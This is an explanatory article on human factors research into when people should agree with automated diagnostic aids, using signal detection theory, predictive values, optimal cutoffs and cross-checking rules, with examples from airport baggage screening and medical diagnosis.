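# Interface and training methods that help people decide when to agree with an automated decision aid

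## What it means to agree with an imperfect aid

An automated diagnostic aid analyzes a case, such as an X-ray image or the readings from a chemical plant, and gives a diagnosis or classification that a person may accept or reject. These aids are usually right but sometimes wrong, and the person makes the final decision and is responsible for it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, ask how people decide when to agree with an aid, how they should decide, and what designers and trainers can do about the difference.

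In airport security, for example, a screener looks at X-ray images of passengers' bags and decides within seconds whether each bag is harmless or might contain a prohibited item. Suspicious bags go to a secondary search, which *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes as typically a manual search and a test for traces of explosives. Airports are increasingly giving screeners software that detects prohibited items automatically, according to *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening* (2025). In *June 2025 experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025), an eye-tracking study by the Swiss security research organisation CASRA, the systems highlight knives and guns on the image.

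Suppose the software puts a frame around a narrow dark shape that could be a knife or a metal pen seen from the side. The screener agrees with the aid by stopping the bag and disagrees by letting it through. The screener faces the same choice when no frame appears, though less obviously, because letting the bag through then means agreeing with the aid's implicit all-clear.

Concurrence means giving the same final answer as the aid, and a concurrence strategy is a person's rule, explicit or not, for when to do so. The term comes from Douglas Wiegmann's 2002 paper *Agreeing with Automated Diagnostic Aids: A Study of Users' Concurrence Strategies*. According to the summary in Swanson's *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (2010), Wiegmann compared how often participants agreed with an aid in light of its reliability. A baggage screener's strategy can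 be as crude as "stop every bag with a frame on it", or it can depend on what the screener sees inside the frame.

A person agrees with an aid when their answers match, whatever the person's reasons. If a screener who is right on 90% of bags ignores an aid that is right on 80%, and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 72% of bags and both wrong on 2%, so they will agree 74% of the time. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that anyone is using the aid. *Effects of Decision Type and Aid Accuracy on User Performance* (Mahoney and Houpt, 2019) distinguishes aids that leave the user to make the original decision from aids that ask the user to agree or disagree with a recommendation, and the user's answer can match the aid's in either case.

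### Four outcomes and two predictive values

Most of the vocabulary comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence. The signal is what the screener is looking for, and everything else is noise. An alarm from the aid is a hit if a signal is present and a false alarm if not. An all-clear is a miss if a signal is present and a correct rejection if not. The same four terms apply to the person's answers.

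Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, works through an aid's record on 100 cases, 40 of which contain a signal:

| | Signal present (40) | No signal (60) |
|---|---|---|
| Aid gives an alarm (56) | 32 hits | 24 false alarms |
| Aid gives an all-clear (44) | 8 misses | 36 correct rejections |

The aid's reliability is the share of all cases on which it is correct, (32 + 36) / 100 = 0.68. Its hit rate is the share of signals it catches, 32 / 40 = 0.80, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, 24 / 60 = 0.40.

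A person who sees the aid's answer needs to know the chance that it is right, which is called its predictive value. None of these figures gives that chance. The hit rate, for example, is the chance of an alarm if there is a signal, but the person doesn't know whether there is a signal. For this aid, the positive predictive value, which applies to alarms, is 32 / (32 + 24) = 0.57, and the negative predictive value, which applies to all-clears, is 36 / (36 + 8) = 0.82. Its alarms are right only slightly more than half the time, while its all-clears are right more than four times in five, a difference that the overall accuracy of 0.68 doesn't show.

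Many researchers use "compliance" for acting on an alarm and "reliance", in a narrow sense, for holding back when the aid is silent; "concurrence" covers both. *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance* (Huegli, 2021), a study with airport screeners and explosives detection systems, states that compliance depends on the positive predictive value. Operators who get many false alarms may start to ignore all alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

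### Why a good aid can give mostly false alarms

Predictive values depend on the aid and also on how common signals are. If *p* is the share of cases that contain a signal, Bayes' theorem gives

positive predictive value = (hit rate × *p*) / [hit rate × *p* + false alarm rate × (1 − *p*)].

With *p* = 0.40, this gives the table's value of 0.57. If the aid stays the same but only 1 case in 100 contains a signal, the hit rate is still 0.80, but the positive predictive value drops to 0.02. Harmless cases are now so common that false alarms on even a modest share of them far outnumber the correct alarms. The negative predictive value rises above 0.99, mostly because nearly every case is harmless.

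Even a much better aid has this problem. Screening programmes in North America find perhaps three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Among 10,000 women, 40 of whom have cancer, an aid that catches 95% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy women would give 38 correct alarms and 498 false ones. The aid would be 95% reliable, but only about 7% of its alarms would be right. A radiologist who took "95% reliable" to mean that each alarm was 95% certain would overstate the chance of cancer about thirteenfold. When cancer is this rare, a device that never gave an alarm would be even more reliable, since it would be correct for 99.6% of the women, but it would find no cancers.

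When targets appear on about 2% of trials instead of 50%, people become less willing to report them, and both their hit rate and their false alarm rate fall, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. So when targets are rare, a larger share of an aid's alarms are false, and its user is also more likely to miss a real target.

### Sensitivity and cutoff

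Signal detection theory distinguishes a change in an observer's willingness to report a target from a change in the ability to see it, with a separate measure for each. The theory assumes that the observer reduces each case to one number, the strength of the evidence for a signal. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of someone on a foggy night who half hears footsteps and half sees an outline. The evidence is stronger on average when somebody is there, but it varies with the fog and with noise in the observer's nervous system.

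If the strength of evidence is plotted over many nights, the nights with nobody there form one bell curve and the nights with somebody there form another further to the right. The curves overlap, and no rule can be right every time in the overlap. The observer can set a cutoff and answer "signal" whenever the evidence exceeds it. The distance between the peaks is the observer's sensitivity, and the position of the cutoff is a policy choice.

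*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives a numerical example. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, with the noise curve centred on 0 and the signal curve on 2. With the cutoff at 0.5, the hit rate (the share of the signal curve above the cutoff) is about 93%, and the false alarm rate (the share of the noise curve above it) is about 31%. Raising the cutoff to 1.5 lowers these rates to about 69% and 7%. The observer now misses far more signals and raises far fewer false alarms, but is no better or worse at telling signal from noise.

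Two formulas recover sensitivity and cutoff from the rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.93) is about 1.5. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, and a d′ of 0 means that the observer cannot tell signal from noise. The measure c is the position of the cutoff relative to the point where the curves cross. The observer leans towards "signal" when c is negative and towards "no signal" when it is positive. In the example, d′ is 2 for both cutoffs, while c changes from −0.5 to +0.5.

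The measures require both curves to be normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal-width assumption especially doubtful, and it can't be tested with yes-or-no answers alone. If the widths differ, d′ changes with the cutoff even though the overlap stays the same.

For the aid in the table, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09 and c is −0.29, so it is biased towards alarms. Manzey and colleagues used a detector with the same values in a 2014 series of experiments, which Schuler reviews. By varying only the share of signals, they moved its positive predictive value from 0.10 to 0.90 and its negative predictive value from 0.98 to 0.41. Anyone who learned to work with the detector in one of these settings would have had to unlearn those habits in another.

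Designers of safety equipment often choose a low cutoff on purpose. A false alarm at the checkpoint, as Landy points out, leads to a search and annoys a passenger, whereas a miss may let a bomb onto the plane. The harm from a miss is a reason to set the cutoff low, even though bombs are rare enough to favor a high one. Experiments on concurrence usually count correct decisions, which treats both errors as equally bad and so greatly simplifies the choice at an airport.

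### What the person knows besides the aid's answer

Sometimes the person has only the aid's answer to go on. For example, an operator may get a warning about a part of the plant that nobody can see and have no other readings to check. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, count Wiegmann's 2002 study among those in which users had no access to the raw data. Without such information, the person cannot distinguish one alarm from the next, and the only useful facts are the two predictive values.

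A baggage screener is usually better off, because they can look at the image themselves. How much this helps depends on the screener. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified screeners detected threats far better than novices did, and a diagnostic aid significantly improved the novices' detection but not the certified screeners'. People with their own evidence have to weigh it against the aid's answer, and how much weight each should get depends on the sensitivity of both the person and the aid.

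Whether people should agree with an aid also depends on which answer it has given. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* reports an expert's review of 33,819 images that both human inspectors and a contraband detection model had judged. The model caught 96% of the contraband, though the true figure may be lower because the tally leaves out items that both the inspectors and the model missed. Only 63% of the model's alarms were right. The inspectors were usually right when they disagreed with an alarm. They cleared 5,313 images that the model had flagged, and 84% of those decisions were correct. But when they rejected images that the model had cleared, they were correct on only 31% of 1,084.

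The same counts suggest that the inspectors' errors and the model's were related. If they had been independent, both would have misjudged about 240 of the same harmless images, but both misjudged 479. Perhaps some harmless objects look like contraband to both people and software. Whatever the cause, a second opinion is less useful when it tends to be wrong on the same cases as the first.

The person may also be able to cross-check, which means looking at further evidence before accepting or rejecting the aid's answer, for example by opening the bag, calling up a video feed, or walking over to inspect the machine. Cross-checking uses resources, often time or attention. In Schuler's experiments, participants had to keep up a manual tracking task while responding to alarms about possible threats, so looking at the threat images took attention away from tracking. The person now has three options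 instead of two, and has to judge whether the extra information is worth the resources. An alarm that is right half the time may well be worth checking, while an all-clear that is right 99 times in 100 may not be, unless a miss would be a disaster.

These situations call for different policies, and a single job can involve all of them. A screener who can't make out a tangle of cables in a bag has little to go on beyond the aid's answer. When the next bag contains a pair of scissors, the screener has good evidence of their own. In either case, the screener can ask for a search, but the queue grows in the meantime.

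### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is accepting an aid's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both errors can happen whether the aid raises an alarm or gives an all-clear. For example, a screener over-relies on the aid by searching a bag because of a false alarm, or by letting a knife through because the aid marked nothing.

Related terms describe habits instead of single decisions. Bartlett and McCarley define misuse as a tendency to act on an aid's judgments uncritically, and disuse as a tendency to disregard or underweight them. Schuler attributes to Dzindolet and colleagues the view that it is inappropriate to distrust an aid that is more accurate than oneself, or to trust one that is less accurate. A single case of over-reliance need not reveal a bad habit, because someone who has only the aid's answer cannot know which alarms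 are false, and any policy of accepting alarms will sometimes lead them to accept a wrong one.

An operator who tries to avoid one kind of error without better information will also make more of the other kind. Suppose an operator who has only the answers of the aid in the table starts to distrust it and rejects 14 of its 56 alarms at random. On average, 6 of the rejected alarms will be false and 8 will be real.

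## The agreement policy that gives the most correct decisions

That operator makes two fewer correct decisions by rejecting 14 alarms at random than by agreeing every time. The best policy changes once the operator can open the bag or has a reason, such as a view of the image, to treat some alarms differently from others.

### With only the aid's answer

Suppose that an aid is right 80% of the time, whether it gives an alarm or an all-clear, and that the person knows nothing else about the case. If the person agrees on a share *q* of cases, the expected share of correct decisions is

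0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.6*q*.

The share of correct decisions rises steadily with *q*, the share of cases in which the person agrees, so always agreeing is the best policy and gets 80% right. Researchers call this policy maximising. Under probability matching, the person agrees about as often as the aid is right, here in 80% of cases, and gets only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% right. In every 100 cases, the matcher rejects 20 answers, 16 of which are correct.

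Koehler and James (2014), in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, explain that matching violates stochastic dominance, the principle that a person should prefer a gamble with a higher chance of winning a prize to an otherwise identical gamble with a lower chance. Each time a matcher rejects the 80% reliable aid, they swap an 80% chance of being correct for a 20% chance. The prize is the same either way, so a preference for risk can't justify the swap.

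Many people who match their guesses to the odds accept that always guessing the likelier option is better once they see both strategies. In an experiment that Koehler and James describe, participants looked at ten pairs of cups, each with a green cup and a red cup, and guessed which cup in each pair hid a coin. They knew that rolls of a die with seven green faces and three red ones had decided the locations. Of those who guessed green seven times and red three times, more than 40% later picked all green as the better strategy when the experimenters described both. Koehler and James suggest that people expect about seven greens in ten and choose guesses that fit this expectation, and that guessing green every time may not occur to them.

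Some researchers defend matching as a sensible response to uncertainty. If an aid's errors follow a pattern that the person knows, such as frequent failures on laptops, it could make sense to reject its answers in those cases. Rejecting the right number of answers doesn't help if the person doesn't know which ones are wrong.

Maximising means giving the answer more likely to be correct, which is not always the aid's answer. In one condition of Schuler's experiment, 30 cases in 100 contained a signal, and the aid gave 24 hits and 28 false alarms, so only 46% of its alarms were correct. A person who always agreed with the aid would get 66 cases right, four fewer than someone who dismissed every alarm. But dismissing every alarm would mean missing all 30 signals, which few employers would accept from a security screener.

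### With evidence of one's own

A screener who can see the image can do better than always agreeing with the aid or deciding alone. Robinson and Sorkin worked out how in 1985, with a model that Bartlett and McCarley call the contingent criterion model. The aid answers first, and the person then judges the case with a cutoff that depends on the aid's answer. The person needs less evidence to say "signal" after an alarm and more after an all-clear.

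The size of the shift follows from Bayes' theorem. Put the zero of the evidence scale midway between the two bell curves, so that the noise curve centres on −d′/2 and the signal curve on +d′/2, where d′ is the person's own sensitivity. Evidence of strength *x* is then e^(d′*x*) times as likely if there is a signal as if there is none. To get the odds of a signal given everything the person knows, multiply this ratio by the odds given the aid's answer. The person should say "signal" when the result is greater than 1, which happens when e^(d′*x*) exceeds

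β = [1 − p(signal | aid's answer)] / p(signal | aid's answer).

Taking logarithms gives the cutoff on the evidence scale:

cutoff = ln β / d′.

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a journal article, has the same rule and adds formulas for the results. If the aid's hit rate is *H*, the aided hit rate is

*H* × Φ(d′/2 − cutoff after alarm) + (1 − *H*) × Φ(d′/2 − cutoff after all-clear),

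where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. For the aided false alarm rate, replace *H* with the aid's false alarm rate and d′/2 with −d′/2.

Suppose half of all cases contain a signal. The person has a d′ of 2 and, working alone, would be right on 84% of cases. The aid has a d′ of 3, as in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, and no bias, so it is right on 93.3% of cases and both its predictive values are 0.933. After an alarm, β is 0.067 / 0.933 = 0.072, its logarithm is −2.64, and the cutoff is −2.64 / 2 = −1.32. After an all-clear, the cutoff is +1.32.

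The odds that the alarm is right are 14 to 1, so the person should overrule it only when their own evidence favors "no signal" by more than 14 to 1. A typical harmless bag gives this person evidence of −1, which isn't strong enough to justify letting the bag through after an alarm.

The table compares four policies over 3,000 cases. The aid is wrong on 200 of them. The table assumes that, for a given state of the world, the person's errors are unrelated to the aid's. In the probability matching row, which follows a model by Bartlett and McCarley, the person defers to the aid on a random 93% of cases and decides alone on the rest.

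| Policy | Wrong answers accepted (of 200) | Right answers rejected (of 2,800) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | 32 | 444 | 2,524 (84.1%) |
| Always agree | 200 | 0 | 2,800 (93.3%) |
| Probability matching | 189 | 30 | 2,781 (92.7%) |
| Best contingent cutoffs | 125 | 29 | 2,846 (94.9%) |

The matcher and the person with the best cutoffs reject almost the same number of the aid's right answers, but the matcher catches only 11 of its errors, while the person with the best cutoffs catches 75. This is because the matcher decides for themselves on randomly chosen cases, whereas the person with the best cutoffs overrules the aid only where their own evidence is strong.

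This person agrees with the aid on about 97% of cases, more often than the aid is right, and still accepts about 62% of its wrong answers. Those 125 errors are over-reliance by the usual definition, but the person can't avoid them without making more errors on other cases. At the cutoff, the aid's answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, so anyone who overrules it on weaker evidence will reject more right answers than wrong ones in those extra cases. A training programme that eliminated over-reliance would therefore make this person's decisions worse.

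The gain over always agreeing is only 46 cases in 3,000, and it is easy to lose. If the person moves the cutoff only half as far as they should, to 0.66 either side of neutral, they get 93.0% right, slightly less than the aid alone. Moving it twice as far as they should gives 93.6%, so with an aid this much better than the person, deferring too much does less harm than deferring too little.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, did this calculation for many pairs of sensitivities. They found that the pair gains most over its better member when person and aid are about equally good. If both have a d′ of 1 (69% correct), the best attainable combination has a d′ of about 1.3 (74%). If the aid has a d′ of 2, a person with a d′ of 1 can raise it only to about 2.06, less than one percentage point. A quick estimate of the best attainable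 d′ is

√(d′person² + d′aid² − 0.3 × d′person × d′aid).

In the example above this gives 3.35, a little more than the exact 3.27.

Meyer and Kuchar found that when an aid is much worse than the person using it, ignoring it does little harm, but trusting it too much can do a lot of harm. When the aid is much better than the person, the danger is trusting it too little. Users usually fall short of the best policy, as *Leaving money on the table* (2025) found in an experiment with 127 participants.

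### Unequal costs and rare signals

So far both kinds of error have counted the same. If they don't, multiply β by a payoff ratio *U*:

*U* = (value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm) / (value of hit + cost of miss).

The numerator of *U* is what is at stake when there is no signal, and the denominator is what is at stake when there is one. A person with only the aid's answer should act on an alarm if its positive predictive value exceeds *U* / (1 + *U*). This threshold is 0.50 when the stakes are equal, but it falls to 0.09 when ten times as much is at stake if there is a signal. The person should then act on alarms even if nine in ten are false.

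For a person with their own evidence, the same payoffs lower both cutoffs by ln 10 / d′, or 1.15 in the example. After an alarm the cutoff is −2.47, so the person should almost never overrule the alarm. After an all-clear it is +0.17, close to neutral, so they should judge the bag almost as they would without the aid. They would then catch about 80% of the signals the aid missed, instead of 38%, but would also stop 12% of the harmless bags the aid had correctly cleared. The distance between the cutoffs stays the same. Meyer and Kuchar point out that the best distance, measured in ln β, depends only on how diagnostic the aid is, not on the payoffs or the person's ability.

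When an aid is accurate enough and one kind of error costs much more than the other, the best policy may be to follow the aid every time, whatever the person thinks. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) gives the example of a control room operator who gets an automated alert that a milk container is empty. The operator can start the cleaning process or go and look inside, and a needless trip costs about 750 shekels. The alert is so much more reliable than the operator's own judgment that the best policy is always to start cleaning, even when the operator suspects a false alert. By the paper's measure, the operator then has no responsibility for the choice, because the alert fully determines it.

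Rare signals move the cutoffs the other way. If only 1 case in 100 contains a signal, both cutoffs in the example rise by ln 99 / 2, or 2.30, and the cutoff after an alarm becomes +0.98. The person now needs positive evidence of a signal before agreeing with an alarm, and should reject about 92% of alarms. Rejecting this many gives the most correct decisions here, even though it looks like the cry-wolf effect.

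A screener following that policy would find fewer than half of the signals, so maximizing the number of correct decisions is a poor goal when signals are rare and important. If the stakes are 99 times as high when there is a signal, the payoffs exactly offset the rarity, and the cutoffs return to −1.32 and +1.32. Nobody can therefore tell whether a screener agrees with alarms too seldom without a numerical estimate of the harm from a miss.

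### When the aid shares its evidence

An aid that answers only yes or no hides how strong its evidence is. In the example, the odds that an alarm is right are 14 to 1, but that is an average over weak and strong alarms. The odds are only about 1.8 to 1 when the aid's evidence is 0.2, just above its neutral cutoff, and about 1,800 to 1 when it is 2.5. A person who could see these values would overrule a weak alarm on modest contrary evidence and accept the strong ones.

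The best way to use them is to add the two pieces of evidence after multiplying each by its source's d′, and say "signal" if the total is positive. In the example, the total is 2 × (person's evidence) + 3 × (aid's evidence). It averages 6.5 when there is a signal and −6.5 when there is none, a distance of 13, and its standard deviation is √(2² + 3²) = √13. The sensitivity of the pair is the distance divided by the standard deviation, and in general

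d′ = √(d′person² + d′aid²).

In this example, optimal weighting gives a sensitivity of √13 = 3.61, or 96.4% correct decisions, compared with 94.9% for the best use of yes-or-no answers and 93.3% for the aid alone. Optimal weighting is the upper limit for a person and an aid whose errors are unrelated.

It requires the person to know how good they are compared with the aid. Someone who doesn't know might simply add the two pieces of evidence with equal weights, which gives

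d′ = (d′person + d′aid) / √2,

or 3.54 in the example (96.1% correct). Equal weighting is nearly as good here because the two sensitivities aren't far apart. It does worse than the aid alone if the person's d′ is less than about 41% of the aid's. With this aid, that would apply to anyone who is right on fewer than about 73% of cases by themselves. Both policies assume that the person can read the aid's number on the same scale as their own impression of the case, which is a lot to ask of a screener with a few seconds per bag.

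### When the person and the aid make the same mistakes

All these figures depend on the person and the aid making unrelated errors. The inspectors and the contraband detection model described earlier shared about twice as many errors on harmless images as they would have if their errors were unrelated. Meyer and Kuchar expect that people and aids will often have correlated information, so they think their own estimates of the benefit are probably too high.

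Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, gives a formula for the best sensitivity that a team can reach when its members' errors are correlated. For a person and an aid whose errors have correlation ρ, it reduces to

d′ = √[(d′person² + d′aid² − 2ρ × d′person × d′aid) / (1 − ρ²)].

The table applies this to the same person and aid, with the aid still sharing its graded evidence. The last column is for a person who uses the weights 2 and 3 from the previous calculation, as if the errors were unrelated.

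| Correlation of errors | Best weights | Weights that ignore the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| 0 | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 0.25 | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 0.50 | 93.7% | 93.2% |
| 0.67 | 93.3% | 92.2% |

At a correlation of 0.67, the person has nothing to add and should follow the aid. At 0.50, they could still help a little, but if they treat their own impression as independent evidence, they do slightly worse than the aid alone because they count the same evidence twice. A screener who notices a long dark shape and then sees the aid frame it should give the agreement less weight if the aid is reacting to the same shape.

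Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this mistake correlation neglect and show in a theoretical model that it can make an informative aid harmful. When the person and the aid share little information, even people who make the mistake benefit from the aid. With moderate overlap, a weak aid makes their decisions worse than having no aid, and only a strong one helps. With high overlap, letting either the person or the aid decide alone is always better. The aid would not harm someone who combined the information correctly, because they could give a redundant aid no weight.

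In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study decision makers who don't fully know how good the human's and the AI's information is. They show that when the human's and the AI's errors are negatively correlated, meaning they tend to fall on different cases, a decision maker can construct strategies that are guaranteed to improve the expected result.

The most accurate aid may therefore not be the best one for a designer to choose. An aid with a d′ of 2.5 is right on 89% of cases by itself, but if its errors are unrelated to the person's, the two together can be right on 94.5%. With the aid that has a d′ of 3 and a correlation of 0.50, the same person reaches only 93.7%.

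### When the person can check

Jessie Yang, who supervised Schuler's dissertation, worked out when a person should cross-check, assuming that the check always reveals the truth. Write PPV for the alarm's positive predictive value. The expected payoffs after an alarm, as Schuler sets them out, are

check: PPV × value of hit + (1 − PPV) × value of correct rejection − cost of checking

accept: PPV × value of hit − (1 − PPV) × cost of false alarm

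reject: (1 − PPV) × value of correct rejection − PPV × cost of miss.

Checking is better than accepting if the loss it prevents when the alarm is false is worth more than the check, that is, if (1 − PPV) × (value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm) exceeds the cost of checking. It is better than rejecting if PPV × (value of hit + cost of miss) exceeds that cost. Together these conditions give a range in which the person should check:

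cost of checking / (value of hit + cost of miss) < PPV < 1 − cost of checking / (value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm).

Suppose that a correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and each check loses half a point. The limits are then 0.5 / 2 = 25% and 1 − 0.5 / 2 = 75%. The person should reject every alarm if fewer than 25% are right, accept every alarm if more than 75% are right, and check every alarm if the share is in between. With the aid whose alarms are right 57% of the time, checking earns an average of 0.50 points per alarm, accepting earns 0.14, and rejecting loses 0.14.

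The rule for all-clears is the same, with the two kinds of stakes swapped. A person should check an all-clear if its negative predictive value is below 1 − cost of checking / (value of hit + cost of miss), provided that checking is also better than calling a signal without checking. If a miss is so bad that the stakes are 200 times the cost of a check, this limit is 0.995, so an all-clear that is right 99 times in 100 would be worth checking.

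If checking takes too many points away from another task, it isn't worthwhile at any predictive value. In Schuler's experiment, a correct answer about a threat earned up to 5 points and a wrong one earned nothing. Schuler estimated that each check lowered the tracking score by 3.97 points. The lower limit of the range for checking is then 0.79, which is above the upper limit of 0.21, so no alarm was worth checking. Participants should have accepted all alarms if more than half were right, and rejected all of them otherwise. Schuler made the estimate by comparing tracking scores on trials with and without a check. Participants chose when to check, so part of the difference may come from weaker trackers checking more often. But the true reduction would have to be below 2.5 points for checking to be worthwhile at any predictive value.

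People who have evidence of their own can check more selectively. In the earlier example, 93% of alarms are right, so a person with only the aid's answer and the payoffs above should accept them all. A person with a d′ of 2 should use both the alarm and the image to work out the chance of a signal, and check when it is between 0.25 and 0.75. About 6% of alarms fall in this range, which corresponds to evidence between −1.87 and −0.77. By checking those alarms and the corresponding 6% of all-clears, the person would get 97.1% of cases right, more than they could by using the aid's graded evidence without checking.

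Checking also makes agreement rates hard to interpret. If 57% of alarms are right, a person who checks every one will agree with 57% of them, and so will a probability matcher. But the checker is right every time, while the matcher is right only 51% of the time. Schuler writes that between the two limits the operator should comply at a rate matching the predictive value and otherwise cross-check, which could be read as advice to match. The derivation supports checking every alarm in that range, which results in the matching rate.

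The same ambiguity affects published experiments. Schuler found that across earlier studies, participants agreed more often with more reliable aids, but some of those studies let participants look at a second display without recording whether they did. If that display showed the truth, participants who looked at it would agree more often with a more reliable aid simply because it was right more often.

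## How people's agreement departs from the best policy

Researchers can't tell from an agreement rate alone whether someone uses an aid well. A person who checks its answers carefully can agree with it just as often as a probability matcher, who agrees about as often as the aid is right. Researchers have to measure agreement separately for the aid's right and wrong answers, and compare the person's accuracy with the best they could have achieved.

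### Measuring how well someone uses an aid

Suppose an aid is right on 80 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and a designer changes its display to try to improve the user's decisions. The table shows the user's results before the change and two possible results afterwards.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
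| Before | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| After, accepting more | 70 | 14 | 76 |
| After, choosing better | 60 | 4 | 76 |

When a question has only two possible answers, a user who rejects the aid's wrong answer gives the right one. The user's correct decisions are therefore the right answers they accept plus the wrong answers they reject.

The user who accepts more after the change accepts more right answers and more wrong ones. Under-reliance falls and over-reliance rises, but accuracy improves because the aid is right four times as often as it is wrong. To find out whether the user has become better at telling right advice from wrong, apply the formula for sensitivity to the two acceptance rates:

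d′ for advice = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted).

This measure is 0.67 before the change and 0.63 after it, so the user is no better at telling right advice from wrong. It is 1.52 for the user who chooses better.

The two outcomes look equally good in a study that reports only accuracy, but they differ if the aid gets worse. If its reliability dropped to 60% and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the user who accepts more would get 64.5% right, slightly less than the 65% they would have got with the old display. The user who chooses better would get 77%.

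The distance from the best policy is the number of correct decisions a person loses by making poor use of what they know. With a d′ for advice of 0.67, the user at the best cutoff would accept about 99% of right answers and 96% of wrong ones. They would make 80.2 correct decisions, hardly more than by always agreeing. The user was therefore about ten decisions short before the change and four short afterwards. The user who chooses better also makes 76 correct decisions but is nine short, because they could reach 85 by accepting more of the aid's answers.

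People make some of the same mistakes without an aid, so measuring an aid's influence on errors requires a baseline. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared physicians who saw an AI's suggested diagnosis with physicians for whom the AI ran but its suggestions were hidden. When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw its suggestion made the same error in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for those who didn't. Attributing all 29 errors to the AI would therefore greatly overstate its influence. The difference between the groups is about 16 percentage points, and with so few consultations, even that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

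### When people have only the aid's answer

The decision is simplest when people can't check an aid's answers and have no evidence of their own. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, they should maximise, which means accepting only answers that are more likely to be right than wrong.

In Wiegmann's 2002 study, as Swanson summarises it, participants who agreed with an 80% reliable aid most of the time were right on about 80% of cases. They did better than participants who agreed less often, as expected, since agreeing on 90% of cases would give 74% correct and matching (agreeing on 80%) would give 68%. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* uses the term "over-matching" for policies between matching and maximising (always agreeing), such as agreeing on 90% of cases.

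Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found in 1995 that few people respond to alarms in an all-or-nothing way. According to Schuler, just under 10% of the study's participants did so, consistently ignoring alarms that were right 25% of the time and following those that were right 75% of the time. Here this amounts to maximising, although researchers call it an extreme response strategy, which makes it sound like a fault. Those participants would be right 75% of the time with either alarm, while a matcher would be right 62.5% of the time. Bartlett and McCarley cite this study and Wiegmann's as examples of probability matching.

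Bliss returned to the question in 2003 with data from seven earlier studies. People who couldn't check individual alarms were much more likely to follow every alarm than people who could. Some participants ignored every alarm, but only when half or fewer of the alarms were right.

All-or-nothing behavior was much more common in the 2014 experiments by Manzey and colleagues, in which participants ran a simulated chemical plant while doing a second task. Behavior counted as all-or-nothing if a participant followed or ignored at least 90% of the aid's answers. When participants couldn't check whether an alarm was right, most responded to alarms this way. Participants ignored at least 90% of alarms only where half or fewer of the alarms were right, which is where ignoring them makes sense.

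Participants responded less sensibly to all-clears, which the aid gave by staying silent. Some accepted nearly all of them in every condition, including one in which only 41% were right. To make the most correct decisions in that condition, they would have had to treat silence as a sign of trouble. A few participants did, but the idea may not occur to most people.

In the other three experiments, participants could check the alarms, and they ignored far fewer of them, even when checking took more effort. But a more demanding second task led them to ignore alarms again. That may have been reasonable, since taking attention away from a task does more harm when the task is demanding.

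Manzey and colleagues' definition allowed exceptions on up to 10% of the aid's answers, which may explain part of the difference between these results and those of Bliss. Schuler also notes that one figure for a whole session can hide a change of strategy. A participant might follow every alarm for the first fifth of the session, notice that most are false, and ignore the rest. The session figure would put them in the mixed category, although they used two all-or-nothing strategies in turn.

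Averaging over participants can be just as misleading. Suppose that 70% of alarms are right, and that 70 of 100 participants follow every alarm while 30 ignore every alarm. The group follows 70% of alarms and is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A group of 100 probability matchers, who each follow a random 70% of alarms, would have the same averages, although nobody in the first group is matching.

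### Following and checking across studies

Schuler's meta-analysis is limited because it pools group results. It covers 22 studies from 1996 to 2021 in which people worked with an imperfect aid while doing another task. Where the data allowed, Schuler distinguished between accepting the aid's answer unchecked and checking it first.

For every 10-percentage-point rise in positive predictive value, the share of alarms that participants followed without checking rose by about 7 points. For every 10-point rise in negative predictive value, the share of all-clears they accepted without checking rose by about 9 points. With the same increases, checking fell by about 5 points for alarms and 9 points for all-clears.

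Participants checked the aid's answer more often than they accepted it unchecked only when its predictive value was below about 70% for alarms and 60% for all-clears. Schuler's conclusion that people use checks appropriately rests partly on an earlier synthesis by Wickens and Dixon, which found that aids less than about 70% reliable do more harm than good.

That conclusion goes beyond the data. The figures on checking come from only three articles for alarms and two for all-clears. The right crossing point also differs between jobs. A crossing point of 70% would be far too low for someone who can check with almost no time or effort, and too high for someone whose second task suffers badly from every check.

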